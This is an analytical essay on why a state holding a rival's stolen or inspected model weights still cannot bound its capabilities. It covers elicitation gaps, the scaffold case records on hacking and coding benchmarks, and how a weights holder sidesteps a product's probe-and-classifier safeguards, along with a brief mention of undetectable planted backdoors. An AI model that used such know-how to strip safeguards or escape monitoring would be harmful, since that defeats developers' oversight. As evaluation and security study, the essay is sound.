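# Why possessing a rival's model weights still leaves its capabilities uncertain

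## What a holder of the weights has, and what is missing

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. A developer produces the weights by training the model and stores them in a file. A spy may steal that file, its owner may let inspectors examine it, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

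Suppose an intelligence service has a copy of a rival country's best model, and its government wants to know how capable the model is. The service can run the model and test it, but the results will show only how the model performed with the tools, instructions and computing time that the service's own staff supplied. The rival's engineers may get better performance from the same weights, and so may the service itself a year later. Following one task from beginning to end helps show where the extra performance could come from.

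### From a prompt to a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and largest training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but has been trained only to continue a text.

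Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong date in leap years, and a tester writes a description of the bug, called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. A computer then uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This process is called inference, and the computation it uses is called inference compute.

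A base model might well respond to the bug report by writing a second bug report, since one often follows another on the web. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant, gets it to treat the prompt as a request. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as code that works.

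Even then the model can only write text, so it cannot open the calendar program by itself. For that it needs a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), which is software that reads the model's output, recognises an instruction to open a file or run a program, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The tester decides when it must stop, how long the model may reason before it works on the code, and how many attempts it gets.

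Finally, a grading program checks the repaired code and records a pass or fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark for programming. A model that repairs 300 of 500 bugs scores 60%.

That 60% describes the weights, the scaffold, the prompt and the budget together. Elicitation is everything the tester did to get the model to show what it can do, and the evaluation protocol is the full specification of the test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score that any feasible elicitation would have got from the same model. This gap can be modest. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the American developer Anthropic's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports scores of 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions.

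### Theft, open release and supervised inspection

A thief who has a private copy of a model's weights still needs the computing power to run it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of the model's layers and connections, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. With both, the thief can run the model without restriction and fine-tune it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

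Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and gain much the same powers, though the largest models take substantial computing power and skill just to run. US and UK government testers have worked on Chinese models of this kind. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most such releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets. They also sort potential users into four groups. Ordinary users run the model more or less as released. Skilled developers fine-tune it with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all of it and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own. An intelligence service could fall into either of the last two groups, and its assessment of the same model would depend on which.

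Under supervised inspection, the owner keeps the weights and lets outsiders examine them on agreed terms. In a commercial precedent described by Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its Chinese developer, Z.AI, published the weights. That arrangement served a company's release decision and all parties were willing, so it is a weak guide to how rival states would behave.

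How much an inspector can learn about a model depends largely on what the inspection terms permit. An inspector who may only look at the weights can count them, identify the architecture and perhaps confirm that the file matches one examined earlier. The inspector would learn little about the model's capabilities this way, because researchers still poorly understand how models work internally. An inspector who may run the model can test it, with whatever tools and time the host allows. Owners would probably be most reluctant to permit fine-tuning, since it lets an outsider produce an altered version of the model, possibly without its safeguards. Yet Tse and colleagues consider tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open release, because they expect a capable recipient to do such fine-tuning anyway. An inspection that excludes fine-tuning would miss any capabilities that appear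 only after it.

### What the file leaves out

RAND treats a model's weights and the know-how around them as separate things to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the companion to RAND's work on weights, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding the weights, raw datasets and computing power. An owner can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models for years.

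Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief of the weights can get value from the stolen model with no further research. But they also count among the insights several methods that improve a finished model's performance, including scaffolds and ways of getting a model to reason in steps. A thief without these methods can therefore use the model on the first day and still fall short of its best performance.

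The most obvious missing piece is the scaffold code. Small differences in it can change a score, as a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release shows. The benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how many of 16 milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In one version of the test, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 with the same weights. A service that tested the model without this prompt would have reported the lower figure, a slight underestimate.

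A holder of the weights also lacks the owner's private tools and data. These hardly matter for some tasks, but there are others where the result is meaningless without tools. Anthropic gave its model protein-design and folding software and had outside laboratories test the molecules it designed. Nearly half of the designs, across 12 targets, attached to the target as intended. A holder of the weights could not download tools the owner had built for itself, but this software was open-source, so the holder could have obtained it if someone on the staff knew it was the right software to use.

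The weights contain the effects of post-training but not the method that produced them. Someone holding a model trained to repair software, for example, lacks the exercises and reward rules that would have made it equally good at something else. Some of this can be recovered, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The owner will usually have other versions of the model too. Anthropic describes snapshots from various points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is useful for testing for dangerous abilities. A thief who took only the released version would have to make a substitute for the helpful-only one.

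A holder of the weights may also lack the owner's computing budget. *Securing AI Model Weights* put the cost of inference for a leading model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, an attempt at the calendar bug that used a million tokens would cost less than $5, and a hundred such attempts at each of 500 bugs would cost less than $250,000. A large developer or a determined state would pay that, but many testers would not. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the regulation of inference, suggests that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, and the hundredfold ratio is not a basis for planning, but they show why a test on a small budget can badly underestimate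 a model.

Last, the file cannot contain techniques that nobody has invented yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That rate does not apply to weights already in hand, because much of the progress came from better ways of training new models, which do not improve an old one. But people can often apply advances in post-training and inference to an existing model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two sources. Future techniques are therefore more likely than before to change what an old model can do.

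Even so, the holder may not be far behind. People can convey some insights in a few sentences of ordinary conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, and outsiders can work out others by watching how a product behaves. A competent team with public scaffolds may come close to the owner's results on ordinary tasks, but the service cannot tell from its own scores how close it has come.

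### One set of weights under two names

Products with the same model weights can still differ. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. The *System Card* describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights", but they have different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same design in June for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

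Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cyber operations. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's together determine which are blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. These filters fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and Anthropic did not report separate scores for it. With the safeguards off, the same weights, under the name Mythos 5.1, produced a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in a version of Firefox, in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's usual defences.

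A foreign service with an ordinary Fable 5.1 subscription would thus have measured the hacking ability of a different model. It would do much better with a stolen copy of the weights, because the second-stage filter is a separate model and the rerouting happens in Anthropic's systems. It would still meet whatever refusals training had built into the weights, since Mythos 5.1 also refuses malicious requests. The two products perform much more similarly outside the restricted subjects. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, and says that safeguard interventions probably lower Fable's results.

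### What possession settles

The holder can establish some facts from the file, including the number of weights and the architecture. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a two-terabyte file contains a trillion weights, and RAND estimated that the leading models of 2024 were in the range of terabytes. The holder can find the architecture in the accompanying code or, with some work, infer it from the structure of the file.

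The holder can use those two facts to estimate how much compute the model needs to run. By a standard rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses on each token, and some architectures use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The holder can also time the model on its own machines. The owner may need less compute than the holder, since methods for more efficient inference are among the insights the holder doesn't get with the weights. Even so, a state holding the weights can make a usable estimate of how many copies of the model a given data centre could run.

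A holder of the weights can also test the model to establish a lower bound on its ability. If the model repairs the calendar bug in a fair test, without being given the answer, then it can repair that bug, and later findings won't change that. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the scaffold, the prompt or the budget may be at fault.

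## Theory: why tests give a floor and inspection gives no ceiling

Some notation makes the difference between a success and a failure exact. Let w stand for a model's weights, T for a task or set of tasks, and B for a budget of money, computing power and staff time. An elicitation procedure, e, is a complete recipe for having the model attempt the task: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the way of choosing among them, and any fine-tuning beforehand. The same procedure can give different results on different days, so S(w,T,e) denotes the expected score, meaning the average over many repetitions. The model's capability relative to the budget is then

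C(w,T,B) = the highest S(w,T,e) among all procedures e that cost no more than B.

Suppose the intelligence service tries three scaffolds on 500 software bugs, and the stolen model repairs 48%, 55% and 60% of them. C(w,T,B) is then at least about 60%, because one procedure within the budget achieved that rate. The elicitation gap is C(w,T,B) minus 60%, which the service can't calculate because it knows only the 60%.

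C(w,T,B) never falls when the budget grows, because every procedure that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Only experiments can show how fast it rises, and researchers have measured this for some tasks.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that tests give a floor and no ceiling has four premises:

1. A score shows what at least one procedure can get from the weights.
2. Testers try only a small fraction of the procedures they could afford.
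3. People go on inventing better procedures while the weights stay the same.
4. Nobody can work out C(w,T,B) from the weights by some other route.

A score shows, almost by definition, what one procedure can achieve, but this is true of expected scores, and a tester sees only actual ones. A score of 300 out of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a cautious floor is nearer 56% than 60%. If a tester tries twenty scaffolds and reports the best result, that result also partly reflects luck, and the tester should rerun the best scaffold on new bugs. Memorisation is a worse problem. If the training data included the published repairs, the model may be reproducing them, and 60% would be an unreliable floor for bugs it has never seen. Even without memorisation, a floor applies only to the kind of tasks tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations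 for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model which answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test should do about as well on other questions from the same set. Real tasks don't come from that set, and a model may do much better on them if they allow approaches the testers never thought of.

Testers leave most procedures untried. A 20-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10<sup>100</sup> forms, and the prompt is only one part of a procedure. But most of those prompts are gibberish, and sensible ones often give similar results. If twenty teams with different methods all scored between 58% and 62%, it would be reasonable to think the maximum was not much higher.

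Barnett and Thiergart would resist this, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full ability. The twenty teams may all have drawn on the same published ideas. Researchers reported in 2022 that language models do better on many tasks when the prompt gets them to write out their reasoning, and before then testers could easily have agreed on scores that were all too low. Models can also pick up a skill from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may therefore look safe and still succeed once someone gives it a few worked examples. Agreement among testers is some evidence of a ceiling, but its strength depends on how varied their methods are. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, treats its own published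 figures as reasonable lower bounds.

As long as the old procedures remain available, new ones can raise the best known score but not lower it, and the gain may be small. A model that already repairs 98% of the bugs in a benchmark can gain at most two points on it. If each token takes two operations per weight, a model that uses a trillion weights on every token can produce only 500,000 tokens with 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so no prompt can make it write out a million-token program within that limit. And if a task depends on a fact that is neither in the weights nor available through the tools, the model can only guess. Most of these ceilings are too high to be useful. Half a million tokens is as long as several novels, and many dangerous programs are far shorter.

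*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches a similar one-sided result from the tester's perspective. It proves that passing a test establishes a minimum for the distinctions a model can draw, but never a maximum.

### A hundred failures in a row

Making more attempts is the simplest way to improve a procedure, and it shows how little a run of failures can rule out. Suppose the model tries to fix one difficult bug 100 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. For p = 3%, this is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5%. A higher p would make such a run even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3%, and the true value could be anywhere from zero to that bound.

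Suppose the rival runs the same procedure another 100 times and can tell when an attempt has worked. If p is 3%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95%. So the service may see no successes from a model that would almost always repair the bug if the rival gave it 100 tries.

More testing lowers the bound, but it takes many more attempts. After 1,000 straight failures, the upper bound on p falls to 0.3%, and 100 further attempts would have at most about a 26% chance of producing at least one success. To bring that chance down to 5%, the service would need 5,840 failures in a row, about 58 times as many attempts as it expects the rival to make. If the rival could make 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success could still be up to 95% after the service's 1,000 failures.

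*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) divides tasks, for a given computing budget, into those a model has practically no chance of solving, those it solves reliably, and those in between. A hundred failures at this bug show that the model can't reliably solve it in a single attempt, but not whether its chance of success per attempt is zero or 3%. A 3% chance would make the task nearly routine for a rival with 100 attempts.

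The calculation assumes, first, that the attempts in the test are independent. Attempts at one bug are independent if the software picks tokens at random each time, with the same prompt and working tools. If the tester has set it to always take the most probable token, the 100 attempts will be nearly identical and count as only one attempt. If a broken tool ruined them all, the service has just tested the tool once, and the success rate with a working tool could be far above 3%.

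If the attempts are not independent, the rival may also gain less from repeating them. Suppose the service had spread its 100 attempts over 100 different bugs. An average success rate of 3% could then mean that the model always repairs three of the bugs and never repairs the others. In that case, 100 attempts at a bug picked at random would have the same 3% chance of repairing it as a single attempt.

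The rival also needs a way to recognise success. It can test a repaired program by running it, and it can see whether an attack on a computer succeeds. Checking a new molecule may take weeks in a laboratory, and there may be no way to check a diplomatic strategy. If the rival has 100 candidate answers, about three of them right, and no way to check them, a random pick succeeds about 3% of the time. With a check that passes every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, about 24% of the answers that pass are right.

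### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Defining capability as the test result would avoid the difficulty. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) comes close to this by treating capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. On that definition, the service has measured the stolen model's capability, within the margin of error, and a second service with a better scaffold would measure a different capability.

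Anyone with the protocol can check such a claim, which is a large advantage. Many published claims are not stated so carefully. As Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) put it in *Frontier Lag*, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. They audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. But the service's government wants to know what the rival could do with the same weights under a protocol of the rival's choosing, and even a carefully stated claim does not answer that if it defines capability by the service's own protocol.

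*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes to the other extreme, defining capability as what a system can do when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, divides capabilities more finely, according to the resources and opportunities open to a system, which it calls affordances. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current position to obtain more affordances. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot saved in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but no contextual capability to do so until someone loads it. In another, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers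 but can browse the web has addition as a reachable capability, because it can find an online calculator.

In these terms, theft changes a model's contextual capabilities but not its absolute ones, because the thief's computers and tools replace the owner's. C(w,T,B) lies between the two, depending on the size of the budget. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and scaffolds as parts of the AI system, so changing the scaffold creates a new system. C(w,T,B) instead treats the scaffold as part of the procedure, which suits a case where the thief takes only the weights and has to find a scaffold elsewhere.

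A success can be an accident rather than evidence of ability. A program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct repair for the calendar bug, and a model told to answer "12" to everything would get seven plus five right. Philosophers have long analysed human ability as conditional, meaning that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. By analogy, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. An experimenter can check for an attempt by varying the question. A model that is adding will change its answer when seven becomes eight, and keep it when the question asks for "the sum of" the same numbers.

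The conditional account has the same logical form as C(w,T,B), since both say that there are conditions under which the model succeeds. One success proves such a claim, but failures refute it only if they cover every possibility. The conditional account also explains why refusals reveal little about ability, because a model that declines to write an attack has not attempted one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction, from cognitive science, between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs because the wording confuses her. Similarly, a base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to different answers. A holder of the weights can read those probabilities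 directly, while a subscriber often can't, so possession reveals some competence that the model's answers don't show.

### Extrapolating from easier tasks

Engineers estimate how much load a material will bear without pulling it apart, and Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, hope AI testing can work similarly. They regard a capability as a disposition, like fragility. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if hit hard enough, and an experimenter measures its fragility by varying the force. For a model, the experimenter would vary the demands of the task. They want to estimate p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features of the situation, π, and properties of the system, θ.

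For cyberattacks, π might include the number of steps an attack needs, the novelty of the flaw and the specialist knowledge involved. Testers would increase each of these, record how fast the success rate drops, and find the point where it falls below some threshold. With a good enough theory, they could use harmless tasks with the same structure to extend the curve to tasks too dangerous to test. The result would be a kind of ceiling and far more informative than a single average score.

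Voudouris and colleagues concede that the theory is missing. Nobody yet knows which features of a mathematical problem or a hacking task make it hard for a language model, so nobody knows which curve to extend. Their list of situational features includes deliberation time and available tools, so a curve measured with one scaffold describes the model with that scaffold. A better scaffold might shift the whole curve, which is a further difficulty for a state assessing a rival.

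### A ceiling against a particular opponent

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the US, hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities as long as testers judge it by its observed behaviour. They allow an exception in principle when the worry is what certain people could do with the model, because evaluators then need only get more out of it than those people could. Evaluators may have advantages such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune it.

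They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match states, whose skills and resources are partly secret. Once the weights leak, attackers can work with the model in much the same way as evaluators. They add that a sophisticated state may see little point in drawing out an ability its own specialists already have, unless the model offers something new or makes the work much cheaper.

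A service that holds a rival's weights will struggle to use this exception. Its opponent is the model's developer, which has post-training methods and private tools that the service lacks, so the service's failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the developer would also fail. It is stronger evidence about third parties. If a well-funded service has spent a year failing to get the model to write a certain kind of attack, a small criminal group with the same weights will probably fail too, at least until new methods become public.

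Barnett and Thiergart also note that evaluators test only for the abilities they think of. Even a perfect ceiling for one task would not limit what the model might do on a task they left out. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify every assumption behind an evaluation, and that development should stop if the developers cannot. An intelligence service could identify and justify its own assumptions in the same way. When it reported that a model "cannot" do something, it would state which procedures its staff tried, what resources they used, and why they believe the rival has nothing much better.

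### Reading the weights without running them

The argument still needs its last premise, that nobody can work out C(w,T,B) from the file itself. Some facts about a network's quality can be read from its weights. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner et al., 2020) showed that, in a collection of 120,000 small image-recognition networks, simple statistics of the weights, such as the mean and variance in each layer, predicted a network's accuracy very closely without running it on any images.

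In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney published a related result based on hundreds of publicly available networks trained by others. They studied the eigenvalues calculated from each layer's weight matrix, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The way the large eigenvalues tail off tracked reported accuracy within a series of similar models and helped distinguish well-trained networks from badly trained ones.

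These methods estimate how well a network does the job it was trained for, usually in a single pass and without tools. Extending them to C(w,T,B) would be difficult, because a statistical predictor has to learn from examples with known answers, and nobody knows C(w,T,B) for any leading model. A service could fit a predictor to benchmark scores instead, but the predictor's estimates would include any elicitation gap in those scores. Predictions based on training compute have the same weakness.

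Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model as it works, rather than only find correlations. By 2026 it had some practical uses, such as Anthropic's cyber probe for Fable 5.1. Engineers usually train a probe on examples of the activity they want to find, and it works only while the model is running. A probe can therefore help inspectors find abilities they already suspect, but they have no comparable method for listing everything a model can do. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that for some kinds of network a trainer can plant behaviour that no practical examination of the weights would reveal.

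Even a complete understanding of the weights would not fully settle what a model can do, because capability also depends on what users add to it. Inspectors might one day establish that a model knows nothing about a certain chemical process, but a user could still put a textbook chapter on it in the prompt. To establish a ceiling, inspectors would have to show that no practical addition could raise the model's capability above it, which requires knowledge of the possible additions as well as the weights.

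### Is "the best possible elicitation" too loose?

One objection to C(w,T,B) is that the best possible elicitation is too loose a standard to be useful, because almost any model can do almost anything with enough money, and nobody can list all the elicitation procedures.

The complaint about money is a fair one against definitions that set no budget, such as that in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. With an unlimited budget, "fine-tuning" could mean training a much better model over the old one, and a random text generator with a reliable check would eventually fix any bug. C would then be about the same for every set of weights, and a government would learn nothing from it about the file its spies had stolen.

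A finite budget prevents this. Suppose the original training cost $1 billion. An ability that appears after $100,000 of fine-tuning very probably came mostly from the original training, while one that takes $800 million owes more to the new training than to the stolen weights. Analysts can also compare the stolen weights with w<sub>0</sub>, the weights of a model that anyone can download. The difference C(w,T,B) − C(w<sub>0</sub>,T,B) is what the stolen weights add. If the ability comes entirely from the tools, or the prompt already contains the solution, the downloadable model will do just as well and the difference will be close to zero. This difference is the right measure of what a thief has gained, but an agreed capability line might concern C(w,T,B) itself, because an attack does the same damage whether the skill came from the weights or the tools.

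Nobody can list every procedure, so nobody can measure C(w,T,B) exactly. Analysts can still narrow it down by making a rough estimate of what a particular rival could get from the model by the end of next year for $10 million, based on evidence about that rival's staff, computing power and past work. A service that reports 60% as the model's limit is also making an estimate, because it assumes the elicitation gap is zero, and it should have to defend that figure like any other.

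## Case records: the same model measured again with better tools

When two teams test the same weights on the same tasks and one gets a much higher score, the lower score had an elicitation gap at least as large as the difference. Researchers have published several such pairs since 2024, mostly on programming, hacking and mathematics. In a few pairs, the second team left out some of the tasks or may have used a newer version of the model, in which case part of the difference has nothing to do with elicitation.

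### Project Naptime, June 2024

In April 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Two groups of tests concerned memory errors, mistakes that let a program read or write data in the wrong part of a computer's memory. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to find an input that made a small program print a result it could never print in normal use. In the advanced memory-corruption tests, it had to find an input that crashed the program. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the first group, and the best model on the second group averaged 0.24. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

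Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published a second test of GPT-4 Turbo. They thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. In Meta's test, the model received the program's source code and had to reply with the right input and nothing else, so it could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Human researchers look for such bugs by guessing, testing the guess and revising it, often many times.

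Naptime, the framework that Glazunov and Brand had been building since mid-2023, let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps in each attempt. It also gave the model four tools: a code browser for looking up any part of the program, a way to run short scripts for exact calculations, a debugger for watching how the program responded to different inputs, and a tool for submitting an answer for automatic checking or giving up. Glazunov and Brand ran up to 20 separate attempts at each task and kept the best result, because models rarely explored several ideas well within one attempt.

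GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score rose from 0.05 in Meta's test, with one attempt, to 1.00 with Naptime, in up to ten attempts. The model scored 0.20 with Meta's original prompt and 20 attempts, and 0.71 with Naptime and a single attempt, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Both tests very probably used the same weights. Glazunov and Brand don't give the model's exact version, but when they repeated Meta's test they got 0.02 on buffer overflows and 0.16 on memory corruption, and the second score is exactly what Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo.

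The other headline gain, from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption, is harder to attribute to better tools, partly because the 0.24 was a different model's score. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand improved the test by installing standard software that detects memory errors more consistently, without changing the model's instructions. It reached 0.42 with 20 attempts, and 0.76 with 20 attempts and Naptime. They then found and removed an unintended easy solution in some of the programs. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with 20 attempts and Meta's prompt, and 0.55 with 20 attempts and Naptime. In this fairer comparison, the better tools added 0.23, less than half the headline gain.

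Glazunov and Brand's results for weaker models show that a second test can easily underestimate a model too. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 20 attempts. After reading the records of its attempts, they suspected that it had not understood the task, because the prompt never mentioned a vulnerability. They added one sentence telling it to find and exploit one, and the score rose to 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo had gained almost nothing from Naptime (0.21 against 0.19), but they expected the same sentence to help it too, so it may not have been too weak to use the tools.

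Despite the new scores, Glazunov and Brand thought such systems still needed substantial progress before they could matter much to the daily work of security researchers. Every program in the benchmark contained a bug, and the model could always reach it by typing an input. In a large real program, much of the work is finding the right place to look. Meta's scores greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tests, but its conclusion about disruption may still have been right in 2024.

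### Software repair on several scaffolds

Programming benchmarks offer more comparisons, because many teams enter the same models in public rankings. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of software bugs, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The lower score came from an early scaffold that searched the code for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, and the higher one came from CodeR, in which several agents share the work. This tenfold rise happened within a year of SWE-bench's release. OpenAI names the model only as "GPT-4", a label that covered several versions, so the two scores may not come from identical weights.

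The same announcement describes a score that doubled with no change to the model or the scaffold. GPT-4o repaired 16% of the bugs in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. To make the Verified version, OpenAI paid professional developers to check the tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair grading. In one discarded task, a repair passed only if it produced a warning whose exact wording was not in the bug report. Easier tasks may account for some of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Bad grading can therefore account for part of what looks like an elicitation gap.

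*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the paper's deliberately simple scaffold, while the best public result known to use that model was 62.2%. The simple scaffold gave the model a file editor and two ways of running commands, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best scaffolds typically allow more inference compute and include features tailored to the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing a test and trying again.

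The higher score dates from 2024, and Pimpale and colleagues published their lower one in February 2025. They knew about the better result but wanted a conservative figure they could compare across 17 models. So a recent score from a competent team can be well below what others have already achieved with the same model.

Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. With the simple scaffold, the June version scored 27% and the October version 33%. Pimpale and colleagues do not specify which version reached 62.2%, so the gap on identical weights was either 35 points (June) or 29 points (October).

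Anthropic reported 49% for the October version using its own simple scaffold, and warned that scores on this benchmark can vary significantly with the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had given the model a similar file editor. The scores from these two simple scaffolds differed by 16 points, though the weights were apparently the same. That is slightly more than the 13-point gap between Anthropic's result and the best public one.

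A gap of this size also distorts forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues projected that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best public scaffolds, and in January 2028 with their simple one. A government relying on the simple tests would have expected that level almost two years later. Newer models soon did well even with simple scaffolds. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported 65% with a 100-line scaffold, above the 54% that Pimpale and colleagues had projected for simple scaffolds in January 2026.

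Small open-weight models can fail for more trivial reasons. While building an open coding agent, Dettmers (2026) found that such models solved none of his tasks, partly because they often got function names slightly wrong when calling a tool. He left the models unchanged but had the scaffold match each wrong name to the nearest real one, and they solved 7% of the tasks. The models also sometimes left out the marker that ends a tool call, and they solved 14% once the scaffold supplied it.

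### Hacking puzzles and the effect of newer models

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles at about high-school level. To solve each one, a person or AI agent has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a deliberately insecure system. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark's testing framework, notes that people and AI agents can seldom do this in one attempt. The benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and in September the developers of a scaffold called EnIGMA reported 72 of 100. In December *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%.

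These figures can't be read as one series because the studies used different models, and two of them left out puzzles that needed unavailable websites or had other faults. None of the studies retested Gemini 1.0 with a better scaffold, so DeepMind's 29% may have been close to that model's limit or far below it.

Turtayev and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with one fixed version of GPT-4o. In the original scaffold, the model could issue ten commands and see only the first 500 characters of each result and the last five exchanges. It solved 26 of 85 puzzles, or 43 when given ten attempts at each. The improved scaffold kept the whole history and allowed 30 commands. It also supplied more hacking software, forced commands into a valid format, and had the model write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through. With this scaffold and five attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4o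 solved 79. Most of the work took a few weeks.

The published 81 came from letting o1-preview, a newer reasoning model, write the plan. Changing models made more difference on the original scaffold, where GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles, GPT-4o 26 and o1-preview 49 with one attempt each. That range of 23 puzzles is still smaller than the 53 more that GPT-4o solved with the better scaffold and extra attempts together. The original scaffold also made GPT-4o look much weaker than the older GPT-4, so a service using that scaffold might have misjudged which of the two models to worry about.

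When Turtayev and colleagues undid the scaffold improvements one at a time, the model solved three to eight fewer puzzles each time. The improvements seem to overlap, which is mildly reassuring for a holder of stolen weights, since a team that missed a few might still have come close to the full score.

### Two scores from one model on one day

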